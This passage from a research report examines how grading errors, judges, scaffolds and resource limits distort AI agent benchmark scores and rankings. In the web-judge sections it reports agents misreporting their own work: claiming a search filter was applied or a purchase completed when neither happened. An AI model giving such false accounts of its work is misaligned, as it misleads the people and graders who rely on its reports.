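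The measured error rate also depends heavily on the definition of an error. Humanity's Last Exam cites a review of its biology, chemistry and health questions in which experts disagreed with the stored answer about 18% of the time. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. A lone reviewer may be wrong, for instance because they don't know about a decades-old paper that supports the answer. Definitions may also explain part of the gap between OSWorld's 10% and SWE-Bench Pro's roughly 30%, because Epoch AI relied on agreement between two reviewers, while OpenAI counted lenient tests even if no agent had benefited from them.

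Auditors can also reach different results with the same definition and evidence. On the 104 attempts that Dong and colleagues gave to every auditor, Claude Sonnet judged 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, GPT-5.5 and one group of people each judged 13.5% wrong, and the other group judged 20.2% wrong. The choice of auditor could therefore change the measured error rate by a factor of more than two, as large as many of the differences between benchmarks.

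The number of grading errors an auditor finds also depends on the evidence available. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 detected 8 false rejections instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet detected 6 instead of 10. An audit that relies on text records may therefore make a grader look better than it is. Question benchmarks are easier to inspect because a reviewer usually has everything on one page.

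Simple agreement between auditors can be misleading because most verdicts are correct. Two auditors who each labelled 90% of failures as genuine, completely at random, would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two human groups agreed on 85.6% of the labels, but their kappa was only 0.59, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The sample was harder than average because it included every attempt on which the models had disagreed. Few other audits can be compared on this point. Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no agreement measure that corrects for chance.

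The choice of tasks to audit can further distort the comparison. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that its model often failed, while the MMLU experts checked a random sample from every subject. Researchers are also more likely to audit benchmarks that are widely used or already have a reputation for errors, so the published error rates may not be typical of either more or less realistic benchmarks.

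### Realism compared with openness, control and borrowed material

Existing comparisons use benchmarks that differ in many ways besides realism, though they still give some indication of where grading errors come from. A better experiment would give the same agents plain and realistic versions of the same tasks, and have the same auditors check the grades for both.

Using an environment the benchmark doesn't control has the clearest effect on grading errors. Dong and colleagues found no broken tasks among the 70 audited failures from WebArena, VisualWebArena and WorkArena, which don't send agents to the open web, but found five among the 23 from AssistantBench, which does. The errors come from the benchmark's lack of control over live websites, which can add a CAPTCHA overnight. A private website can look just as realistic to the agent without changing unexpectedly. Question benchmarks mostly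 avoid this problem, though MMLU's accounting questions can go out of date when the rules change.

Openness also causes grading errors, whether or not a task is realistic. Graders do badly on reading-comprehension questions with many acceptable answers, even though these have no lifelike setting. A ServiceNow ticket is lifelike but has only a few acceptable field values. Comparing WebArena with WorkArena also supports this, since both involve work on websites but WebArena more often needs a free-text answer.

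Many of the errors in both MMLU and SWE-bench arose because benchmark builders reused exam questions or software tests without some of their original context. This probably does more harm in realistic benchmarks, since real software projects may contain more unwritten context than textbooks. But realistic benchmarks don't have to reuse tests, because builders could write new ones for real software tasks.

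Narrow tasks can also have poor graders, even without ambiguous requests or changing websites. KernelBench asks models to write short, fast functions for graphics processors, and its grader compares each function with a correct one on automatically generated inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that these inputs covered so few kinds of case that the benchmark overstated models' ability to write correct functions by 31 percentage points.

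These findings suggest that realism doesn't produce grading errors by itself. But realism still matters, because ordinary work often involves open-ended requests, changing surroundings and unwritten context. A benchmark that copies such work faithfully will include these difficulties unless its author controls them. WorkArena could avoid many of them because companies already record some of their work in fixed fields, but advice such as the rail pass recommendation doesn't fit into such fields.

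## What do grading errors and repairs do to scores and rankings?

Grading errors matter little when comparing two agents if one is far better than the other. But the leaders in a ranking are often only a few points apart, so grading errors can decide who comes first. A short formula shows how much these errors change a score.

### The observed pass rate

Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeed, β the share of these that the grader rejects, and α the share of failed attempts that it accepts. The passes then consist of correct attempts that the grader recognises, p(1 − β), and wrong attempts that it misses, (1 − p)α. The observed pass rate q is their sum:

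q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α

Suppose a grader rejects 10% of correct attempts and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If an agent gets 80 of 100 attempts right, the grader accepts 72 of those 80. It also accepts one of the 20 wrong attempts, so the agent scores 73% instead of 80%.

| True success | Correct attempts that pass | Wrong attempts that pass | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 4% | 22% |
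| 80% | 72% | 1% | 73% |
| 90% | 81% | 0.5% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

The score is slightly too high for the weak agent and much too low for the strong ones. The two kinds of error cancel when p equals α/(α + β), which is one third in this example. The grader also multiplies every difference between agents by 1 − α − β, so a true gap of 10 points becomes 8.5, and measured progress is slower than real progress.

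Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive these results for model judges, but the algebra applies to any grader that passes or fails each attempt. Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

p = (q − α) / (1 − α − β)

To use the formula, people have to check a sample of the grader's verdicts and estimate α and β from it. In an example from Lee and colleagues, a judge accepts 30% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of correct ones and gives a system a score of 30%. By the formula, that system may have got nothing right. Narrowing the range of plausible true scores to less than 10 points takes about 200 human-checked answers.

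### Why broken tasks set a ceiling

The calculation above assumes that wrong rejections happen at random on any task. In that case, a perfect agent that tries each task three times would pass at least once on 99.9% of them. If the graders for 10% of the tasks instead reject every correct solution, a perfect agent would still score 90% on a single attempt, but more attempts would not raise its score.

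As agents approach such a ceiling, their scores flatten even if the agents keep improving. A slowdown of this kind on SWE-bench Verified led OpenAI to audit the remaining failures.

A benchmark's error rate does not directly determine the highest possible score. About 10% of OSWorld's tasks had serious errors when Epoch AI reviewed them, and the best score had reached 90.2% by August 2026. That score may not be the limit, because some of the errors are lenient checks that let more attempts pass, and XLANG Lab has changed tasks since the review.

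### Errors that favour one system

If a grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every agent, the better agent still has the higher expected score, as long as α and β add up to less than 100%. A reversal in ranking that isn't due to chance requires error rates that differ between agents.

Suppose agent A correctly completes 80% of a set of spreadsheet tasks and agent B completes 75%. Some of the grading scripts recognise typed numbers but not formulas. Agent A uses formulas more often, so the scripts reject 15% of its correct work and only 5% of agent B's. If the scripts accept no wrong work, A scores 68% and B about 71%.

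Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found a large difference of this kind on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents. HAL had tested nine models on airline customer service with two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it step by step. One scaffold was specific to this benchmark and the other was for general use. On the 41 tasks that involve looking up or changing the airline's records, the general scaffold scored 13 points lower.

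Much of this gap came from how conversations ended. The grader runs only after a formal ending, such as a transfer to a human colleague. The general scaffold often sent a closing message and stopped, which didn't count as a formal ending. As a result, the grader ran on only 51% of the general scaffold's attempts, compared with 98% of the specialised scaffold's, and HAL recorded the ungraded attempts as failures. When Liu replayed the recorded actions and applied the benchmark's own grading rule, the general scaffold's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap.

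Most of the newly passing attempts were on tasks where the correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent could pass them without doing much. On tasks that require a change to the records, the general scaffold improved only from 28% to 33%. Every newly passing attempt on these tasks contained the required change, so those gains were real. HAL's maintainers confirmed the fault and added a warning to the results page.

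Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, examined a collection of web-agent attempts that experts had labelled as successes or failures. The experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while verdicts from a small model judge, GPT-4o-mini, put GPT-4o first. The two agents were only about a point apart by the experts' labels, so a small difference in grading could reverse their order. The benchmarks' own scripts rejected 42% of the attempts that the experts considered successful, but this lowered the average score by only 8.6 points, because most attempts had failed and false acceptances offset some of the rejections.

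Correcting scores can also reverse a ranking if researchers measure the grader's errors on one system and assume they apply to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had model judges grade answers to biology questions. One judge passed Qwen 2.5's correct answers 38 percentage points more often than its wrong answers. For Gemma 3, the difference was only 9 points, so the judge barely distinguished its correct answers from its wrong ones. When Fiedler applied the same error rates to both models, the corrected comparison confidently favored the wrong model.

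Some rankings are more robust to grading errors. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, reports 500 simulations that added random grading errors at the rates found in a human check. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 stayed first and second every time, and only the closely matched models in third to fifth place swapped positions. But the simulations gave every model the same error rates for each type of criterion, so they couldn't show the effect of a grader that favoured one model's way of working.

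### Stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how false acceptances affect the SWE-bench Verified ranking by using GPT-5 to write extra tests. GPT-5 first wrote tests for parts of the changed code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote plausible but wrong fixes that passed all the tests so far, and added tests to catch them.

Yu and colleagues applied the new tests to 11,041 fixes by the 30 leading agents, all of which the original tests had accepted. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The average agent lost 14.6 points, and all 30 agents changed rank.

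| Agent | Original score | Score with stronger tests | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM's agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 5th to 6th |

α is the share of wrong fixes that the grader accepts, which is different from the share of accepted fixes that are wrong. Suppose the leading agent's true success rate is 62.2% and the original tests rejected none of its correct fixes. Then it produced wrong fixes for 37.8% of the tasks, and the original tests accepted enough of them to add 16.6 points to its score, so α is 16.6/37.8, or about 44%.

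One task is to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The original test uses only a text password, so it accepted 25 fixes that would fail on a password entered as a number because they don't convert it to text.

The new tests can be wrong too, since GPT-5 could see the reference solution when it wrote them. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that the new tests for 53 of them required details specific to the reference solution. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Leaving out the 53 tasks instead would have reduced the number of rejected fixes to 1,683 and the average loss to 11.2 points, which still means that the original tests let through many wrong fixes.

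These stricter scores may still be inaccurate, because the new tests only recheck fixes that had already passed and so can't restore a correct fix that the original tests rejected. Aggarwal and Hu's experiment with looser tests suggests that the original tests rejected many correct fixes as well. An agent's original score may be close to the truth if the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected fixes roughly balance, even though many of the individual verdicts are wrong.

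### How CORE-Bench scores rose from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published scientific papers using the papers' code and data. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the benchmark's hardest version with HAL's standard scaffold. Within days, the score rose to 95%. Sayash Kapoor's *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (December 2025) attributes the rise to two changes.

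The larger one was a new scaffold. When Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the HAL team, ran the same model in Anthropic's Claude Code, it scored 78%. That is 35 of the 45 tasks instead of 19, under the same grading rules.

The HAL team then corrected the grading by hand. For each numerical answer, the grader had accepted a range that the team calculated from three runs of the paper's code. If all three runs gave the same number, the range was a single point, and the grader rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Other tasks had instructions with more than one valid reading. The team judged the agent's answers to eight affected tasks correct and removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online. After these changes, the agent passed 42 of 44 tasks, or 95.5%.

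The new scaffold therefore accounts for about 36 points of the rise, and the corrected grading for about 18. This split depends on the order in which the changes are counted. Kapoor gives a manually corrected score only for the Claude Code run, but some of the original run's failures might also have been grading errors. HAL's results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, still lists the automatic score of 77.78% first, with the corrected one in brackets. Comparing other agents' uncorrected scores with 95.5% would be unfair to them.

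Changing the scaffold also reversed a ranking, with no change in the grading. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51% and Opus 4.5 scored 42% with HAL's scaffold, but with Claude Code they scored 42% and 78%, respectively.

Correcting the grading didn't make the benchmark useful again for comparing the best agents. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that on a corrected edition from June 2026, the top agent scored 100% and the next four each scored 97.4%.

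### Remembered solutions and unfair tests

Because SWE-bench's projects are public, a model's training data may include the solutions. That would help on any test, but it would help most when the test requires a detail missing from the task description, because an agent can then pass only by guessing the detail or recalling it from training.

OpenAI found an example in a Django task about forms for editing several records at once. The original programmer added an option named edit_only, which stops people from using these forms to create new records. As with get_annotation in the pylint task, the hidden tests require a name that the task description doesn't mention.

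GPT-5.2 passed the hidden tests. Its written reasoning referred to an edit_only option that Django had introduced in about version 4.1, and predicted that the tests would check for the new behaviour. The task was one of 31 that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the best score had improved over the previous six months. OpenAI doesn't show that GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, and the model may have inferred some details from the project's usual style.

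To find out how common such memorization is, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID number. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much it raised each model's score.

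In the formula, unfair tests have a lower β for a model that has memorized the solutions. If two models are equally skilled, the one that has memorized more of Django's release notes can then score higher and appear to be better at programming.

### Memory and processor limits

An agent's score can also depend on the computer it uses. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task, but testers enforce the recommendation differently. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one Claude model on the same tasks under six settings. The strictest stopped a task's programs as soon as they went over the recommendation, and the most generous had no limit.

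The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limit than under the strictest limit. Failures caused by the computer system fell from 5.8% of tasks to 0.5%, but this accounts for only part of the difference. Raising the limit to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score, because many of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose by almost 4 points while system failures fell by only 1.6 points, because the agent could use methods that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages.

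In one task, the agent must fit a statistical model to data. Some AI models begin by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages, and under a strict memory limit they run out of memory before writing any code. Others write the necessary mathematics themselves and need much less memory. Both methods are reasonable, so the models' ranking depends partly on the memory limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to doubt leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their settings.

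### Repairs and comparison over time

Repairing a broken task makes later scores more accurate but harder to compare with earlier ones. Suppose 36 of OSWorld's 361 tasks are impossible to pass and an agent completes 70% of the others. It scores 63%. If XLANG Lab repairs the 36 tasks and the agent does equally well on them, its score rises 7 points to 70%, which looks like progress even though the agent hasn't changed.

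The July 2025 overhaul of OSWorld changed most of its instructions and grading functions. Epoch AI found that XLANG Lab later changed about another 10% of the instructions. Many people left out the label "Verified" and still called the benchmark OSWorld, so results from different sets of tasks appeared under the same name. Epoch AI praised the effort to correct errors but considered such continual changes very unusual for a benchmark meant to stay fixed.

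When only the grader has changed, researchers can apply the new version to saved attempts. This doesn't work for a changed instruction, because the agent never saw the new wording. Even a change to the grader alone can affect the ranking, as Liu found by regrading attempts from three parts of τ²-bench:

- In the banking tasks, the maintainers announced their corrections and published scores from before and after. The corrections still moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.
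- In the airline tasks, a new release changed the success criteria for 14 of 50 tasks without a warning that old and new scores weren't comparable. Regrading four models' attempts changed their scores by between −7 and +2.5 points and reversed the order of two of them.
- In the telecom tasks, the regrading program misread four files and left out the simulated customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the program still finished and printed a result.

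Liu recommends naming the exact version of the grader and task data with every score, and publishing the changes whenever someone regrades old attempts. τ²-bench now lists results from its 1.x and 2.0 versions separately. XLANG Lab has also become more precise, and its paper on OSWorld 2.0 names the release used for all its runs, v2026.06.24.

### Chance in small benchmarks

A perfect grader would still leave some uncertainty, because a benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks that an agent might face. For a pass rate p on n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is approximately

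1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

XLANG Lab's paper on OSWorld 2.0 reports that Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the benchmark's 108 tasks. With a margin of error of about 8 points, its success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 28%. GPT-5.5 scored 13.0%, which is 7.6 points lower. If the two results were independent, the margin of error for the difference would be about 10 points, which is larger than the difference itself. Because both agents attempted the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison might show more clearly whether one is better.

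More tasks would reduce the margin, but long ones are expensive. Running Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task, or $7,800 for the whole benchmark. Reducing the margin from 8 points to 2 would take roughly 1,600 tasks and cost more than $110,000 for one agent. Someone would also have to write and check almost 1,500 new tasks.

Larger benchmarks have the same problem when scores are close. Huang compared all 45 pairs among the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, giving each of the 12 software projects equal weight. In 39 pairs, the lead was smaller than 2 points or too uncertain to show which agent was better. After Huang corrected for the higher chance of a false lead across 45 comparisons, no pair had a reliable winner. A fall from first to fifth place, like TRAE's, can therefore reflect small differences between agents.

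An agent's score also varies from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified with identical settings. The gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when they set the models to always choose the most likely next word, which in theory should produce the same result every time.

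Small differences between runs have more time to grow on long tasks. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work in business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. The variation was largest on complex tasks that involve several applications. Repeated runs reduce this uncertainty, and the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 requires at least five per task, according to *DeltaSelect* (2026). But repetition doesn't correct a faulty grader or show how the agent would do on tasks outside the benchmark.

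### Scores in safety decisions

AI companies use some of these scores to decide when a model needs more safeguards. OpenAI says that tracking and forecasting how well models can do software engineering on their own is an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from AI.

Suppose a company plans to add safeguards once a model can complete 80% of a set of tasks related to a dangerous ability. If the grader has the error rates from the first example, a model won't score 80% until its true success rate is about 88%. If a quarter of the tasks are broken and reject every solution, no model can reach the threshold. A repair to the benchmark or a larger memory limit might also raise scores suddenly and prompt an alarm about a model that is no more capable than the last one.

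A high score can also serve as evidence of safety. Suppose a hospital will let an agent update patient records if it scores at least 95% on a set of test cases. An agent that gets 10% of the cases wrong would qualify if the grader missed half of its mistakes.

Small samples can be falsely reassuring even when every grade is correct. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test of a dangerous ability, its true success rate on such tasks could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who can run the model repeatedly might need only a handful of attempts to succeed.

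## Can human reviewers or model judges replace scripted checks?

Suppose an agent's travel report contains the right totals, reaches the finance director as required, and recommends the cheaper ticket, so it passes every scripted check. The report is also eleven pages of tables, with the recommendation on page nine and a paragraph blaming one salesman by name. Few benchmark designers would think to write a check for that paragraph, but anyone who reads the whole report will notice it.

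More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made for the office tasks in *GDPval* contained stray black squares, until OpenAI added a prompt telling the model to check how its files looked. A script that only extracts the text and compares the numbers could easily pass such a document.

Maintainers also want code that other programmers can read, that matches the style of the rest of the project, and that comes with documentation and its own tests. Hidden tests rarely capture these qualities because they check only what the code does when it runs.

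### METR's review of 15 code changes

In August 2025, METR compared hidden tests with a judgement of the work as a whole on the 18 programming jobs mentioned earlier. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a large library of JavaScript functions, and three from hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. The projects' developers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each job, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

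METR picked one attempt at random for each job and had time to review 15 of them. The reviewers asked whether the project could merge the change without substantial extra work, and looked for five types of fault. They judged none of the 15 ready to merge, including the four that had passed all the hidden tests.

| Type of fault | 11 attempts that failed the tests | 4 attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
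| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Errors of formatting or type notes | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as code that is hard to read | 64% | 50% |

The tests mostly worked as a check on the main function, which was right in three of the four attempts that passed. But passing attempts had the other faults about as often as failing ones. Only four attempts passed, so each accounts for 25 percentage points, and small differences between the columns are not meaningful.

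One task was to write a function that cuts a section out of a text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The agent's function passed all 26 of the developers' tests, but METR marked it down because it lacked adequate tests and documentation, repeated work done by an existing function, and checked its inputs unnecessarily. The reviewers estimated that a person could fix these problems in 15 minutes.

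For the four passing attempts, the estimates averaged 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical job. The agent had therefore done much of the work, which a verdict of "not mergeable" doesn't show. METR's staff made these rough estimates without consulting the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have unusually high standards, so another employer might have accepted some of this code.

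### What maintainers would merge

In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written changes for 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Two were from scikit-learn, one was from Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one was from pytest, a testing tool. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a change, and asked them to overlook missing tests because nobody had instructed the agents to write any.

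The changes came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

Maintainers also reject human code, sometimes for reasons of taste. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%:

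corrected rate = AI acceptance rate / human acceptance rate

If the maintainers would merge a model's changes for 34% of the tasks, its corrected rate is 0.34/0.68 = 50%.

After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rates were still 24 points below the test scores on average, compared with 35 points without it. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have met their standard.

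Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not fix the reported problem or broke something else, so the review also caught incorrect code that the tests had accepted. It showed differences between models that would not be visible from test scores alone. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models', and the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

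The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so the study cannot separate that project's standards from that reviewer's.

Each agent submitted one version with no chance to revise it, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and expects that better prompting would fix many of the faults. The results are also weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, because the newest model in the study is more than a year old.

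The true gap could be smaller for two further reasons. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which were already in their projects, and accepted them more readily. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. When it checked 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks, it found a wrongly rejected change for only one task. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that SWE-bench Verified's tests reject correct fixes much more often than that. The two findings may both be right, because a fix can solve the reported problem and still not be fit to merge. However, METR did not choose the 31 changes at random.

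### Expert comparisons in GDPval

SWE-bench has tests to compare with a reviewer's opinion, but much office work has no such tests, and GDPval relies mainly on human graders. An expert in the relevant occupation receives the request and reference files and ranks two or more unlabelled versions of the finished work, one of them by a human professional. The experts often consider structure, style, format and relevance as well as correctness.

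Expert grading is slow. OpenAI collected three responses from each model for each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade every response, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so every model OpenAI adds requires roughly a full working year of one person's time.

The experts also disagreed with each other fairly often. GDPval gives the AI's version a score of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and defines the agreement between two experts' scores as

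agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

By this measure, the experts' average agreement was 71%, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. A single expert's verdict on a single document is therefore weak evidence, and the benchmark needs many verdicts to produce a dependable score. Some of the disagreement may not be error, since two finance directors may reasonably prefer different reports.

OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5. Its agreement with the experts was 66%, close to the 71% agreement among the experts themselves. The grader did worse on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier findings that models often favour their own output. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably. Some needed internet access, and others required it to run programs in languages other than Python. OpenAI still recommends grading by human experts.

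*Joules-to-GDP* tested a cheaper judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on work from the same benchmark. The judge agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%). This does not show that it is better than OpenAI's grader, because the study counted wins and ties as the same, which makes agreement easier. With so few comparisons, its true agreement rate could also be from about 55% to 84%.

### Model judges on web tasks

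Judging whether an agent completed a web task is less subjective than comparing two business reports, so people agree more often and researchers can measure a judge's mistakes more clearly. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,302 attempts by four agents on WebArena, VisualWebArena, AssistantBench, WorkArena and a harder version of WorkArena. Six experts labelled the attempts as successes or failures. On a subset that two experts labelled, they agreed 89% of the time.

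Lù and colleagues then checked 12 model judges and the benchmarks' own scripts against these labels, measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of a grader's passes that are correct. Recall is the share of real successes that the grader passes, or 1 − β in the earlier notation.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
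| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 68.8% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL as judge | 64.3% | 89.8% |

The scripts rejected 44% of the successful attempts. In one example, the question was which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and failed because the script accepted only the park's name. The model judges recognised far more of the successes, but at least 30% of the attempts that each judge passed had failed.

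Replacing the scripts with a judge therefore exchanged one kind of error for another, and didn't always improve the ranking. On WebArena, the experts gave the GPT-4o agent a success rate of 42.3% and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. The scripts gave them 25.6% and 29.5%, and the GPT-4o judge gave them 50.0% and 52.6%, so both methods wrongly ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent above the GPT-4o agent.

Whether scripts or the GPT-4o judge worked better depended on the benchmark. Every attempt that WorkArena's scripts passed was a real success, as one would expect where results are stored in fixed fields. On AssistantBench, where agents answer in their own words, only 25% of the attempts the scripts passed were real successes, compared with 78% of those the judge passed. AssistantBench supplied 33 of the tasks, so its figures are rough.

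Many of the judges' mistakes came from accepting the agent's own account. In one task, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. No filter was in place, but the judge repeated the claim as fact. In another, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal put it in the basket and stopped, but the judge described a completed purchase.

Judges were also poor at spotting unwanted side effects, which scripts often miss too. When Lù and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini whether an agent had taken unnecessary actions that might do harm, only about 7% of its warnings matched the experts' labels.

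### How the choice of judge changes the score

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, designed a judge to avoid some of these mistakes. They needed one for Online-Mind2Web, their benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, where scripts would soon break. Their method, WebJudge, has three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
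2. It rates each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the relevant ones.
3. It decides whether the attempt succeeded from the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

WebJudge doesn't read the agent's final message, because Xue and colleagues found that these messages often contain false statements. With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with human labels 85.7% of the time, compared with between 67% and 80% for earlier methods.

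The choice of model inside WebJudge still made a large difference to the scores. Human reviewers found that Operator, OpenAI's web agent, had completed 61.3% of the tasks. For the same attempts, WebJudge put the figure at 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with o4-mini. When Xue and colleagues repeated the grading three times with GPT-4o, the agents' scores had an average standard deviation of only 1.1 points. A judge can therefore be consistent from run to run and still shift agents' scores when its model is replaced. If a company updates that model without notice, agents may seem to have improved or declined.

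A stricter judge is not necessarily better. Of the AgentRewardBench attempts that WebJudge with o4-mini passed, 82% had actually succeeded, almost the same share as for the scripts. But it rejected so many successful attempts that its estimates of the agents' success rates were off by 10.5 points on average, compared with 9.8 for the scripts.

### Newer judges on phone tasks

More recent models make better judges. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 judges, which combined six judging methods with five models, on 931 attempts at phone tasks, such as finding a car park in a map app. The attempts came from four agents on six benchmarks, and two to four people labelled each one. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Pairs of human annotators agreed 88.4% of the time before they discussed their differences, so the best judges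 performed roughly as well as an individual person.

The most accurate judge was Gemini 3 Flash, given only a simple prompt, the list of actions and 48 screenshots spread across the attempt. With GPT-5-mini, this simple method was as accurate as one of the specialised methods and used about a sixth as much text and image data.

The models made different kinds of mistakes. Wang and colleagues looked at the hardest cases, in which at least four of five existing methods gave the wrong verdict. Judges using GPT-5-mini made 30 false rejections and 18 false acceptances in these cases, often because they relied on the last screenshot and missed a success shown earlier. Judges using Qwen2.5-VL made 7 false rejections and 71 false acceptances, many of them because they overlooked a condition such as the "nearest" car park. When Wang and colleagues ranked the four agents' results on the six benchmarks,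 changing the judge moved some results by up to 13 places.

A good script can still outperform these judges. Wang and colleagues compared three of them with the scripts for tasks from AndroidWorld, one of the six benchmarks. The scripts matched the human labels for 94.6% of attempts, while the judges matched 88.8% to 92.2%. They also trained a small agent on each grader's verdicts. The agent trained on the scripts' verdicts reached a success rate of 54.6% on the easier tasks, and those trained on the judges' verdicts reached 39.9% to 45.4%. This second comparison somewhat favours the scripts, because they also graded the final test.

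### The MCP-Atlas judge

Comparing a model judge's grades with human labels gives an overall error rate but doesn't show whether the judge follows its own rules. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a wider audit of graders. MCP-Atlas measures how well agents use outside software tools to answer questions. One model judge grades all 500 tasks by comparing the agent's answer with a list of separate factual claims. It is instructed to accept numbers within 5% of the correct value.

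Zhang and colleagues gave the judge answers whose correct grades they already knew.

| Answer given to the judge | Correct behaviour | Tasks with an error (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | Accept every claim | 25 |
| The same input, graded twice | Give the same verdict | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase | Accept | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off | Accept | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | Reject | 40 |

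As with the coding agents in the previous section, the judge's verdicts varied even though Zhang and colleagues had set it to always choose the most likely next word. If verdicts change independently and equally often in each direction, the total score would typically move by only √72/500, or about 1.7 points, between two gradings. The effect on a single task is more serious, since the same answer could pass or fail.

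The paraphrase test weakens one of the main arguments for using a judge, which is that it can recognise a correct answer in different words. The judge in this test failed to do so on 9% of tasks. An exact text match would do much worse, because it would reject nearly every paraphrase.

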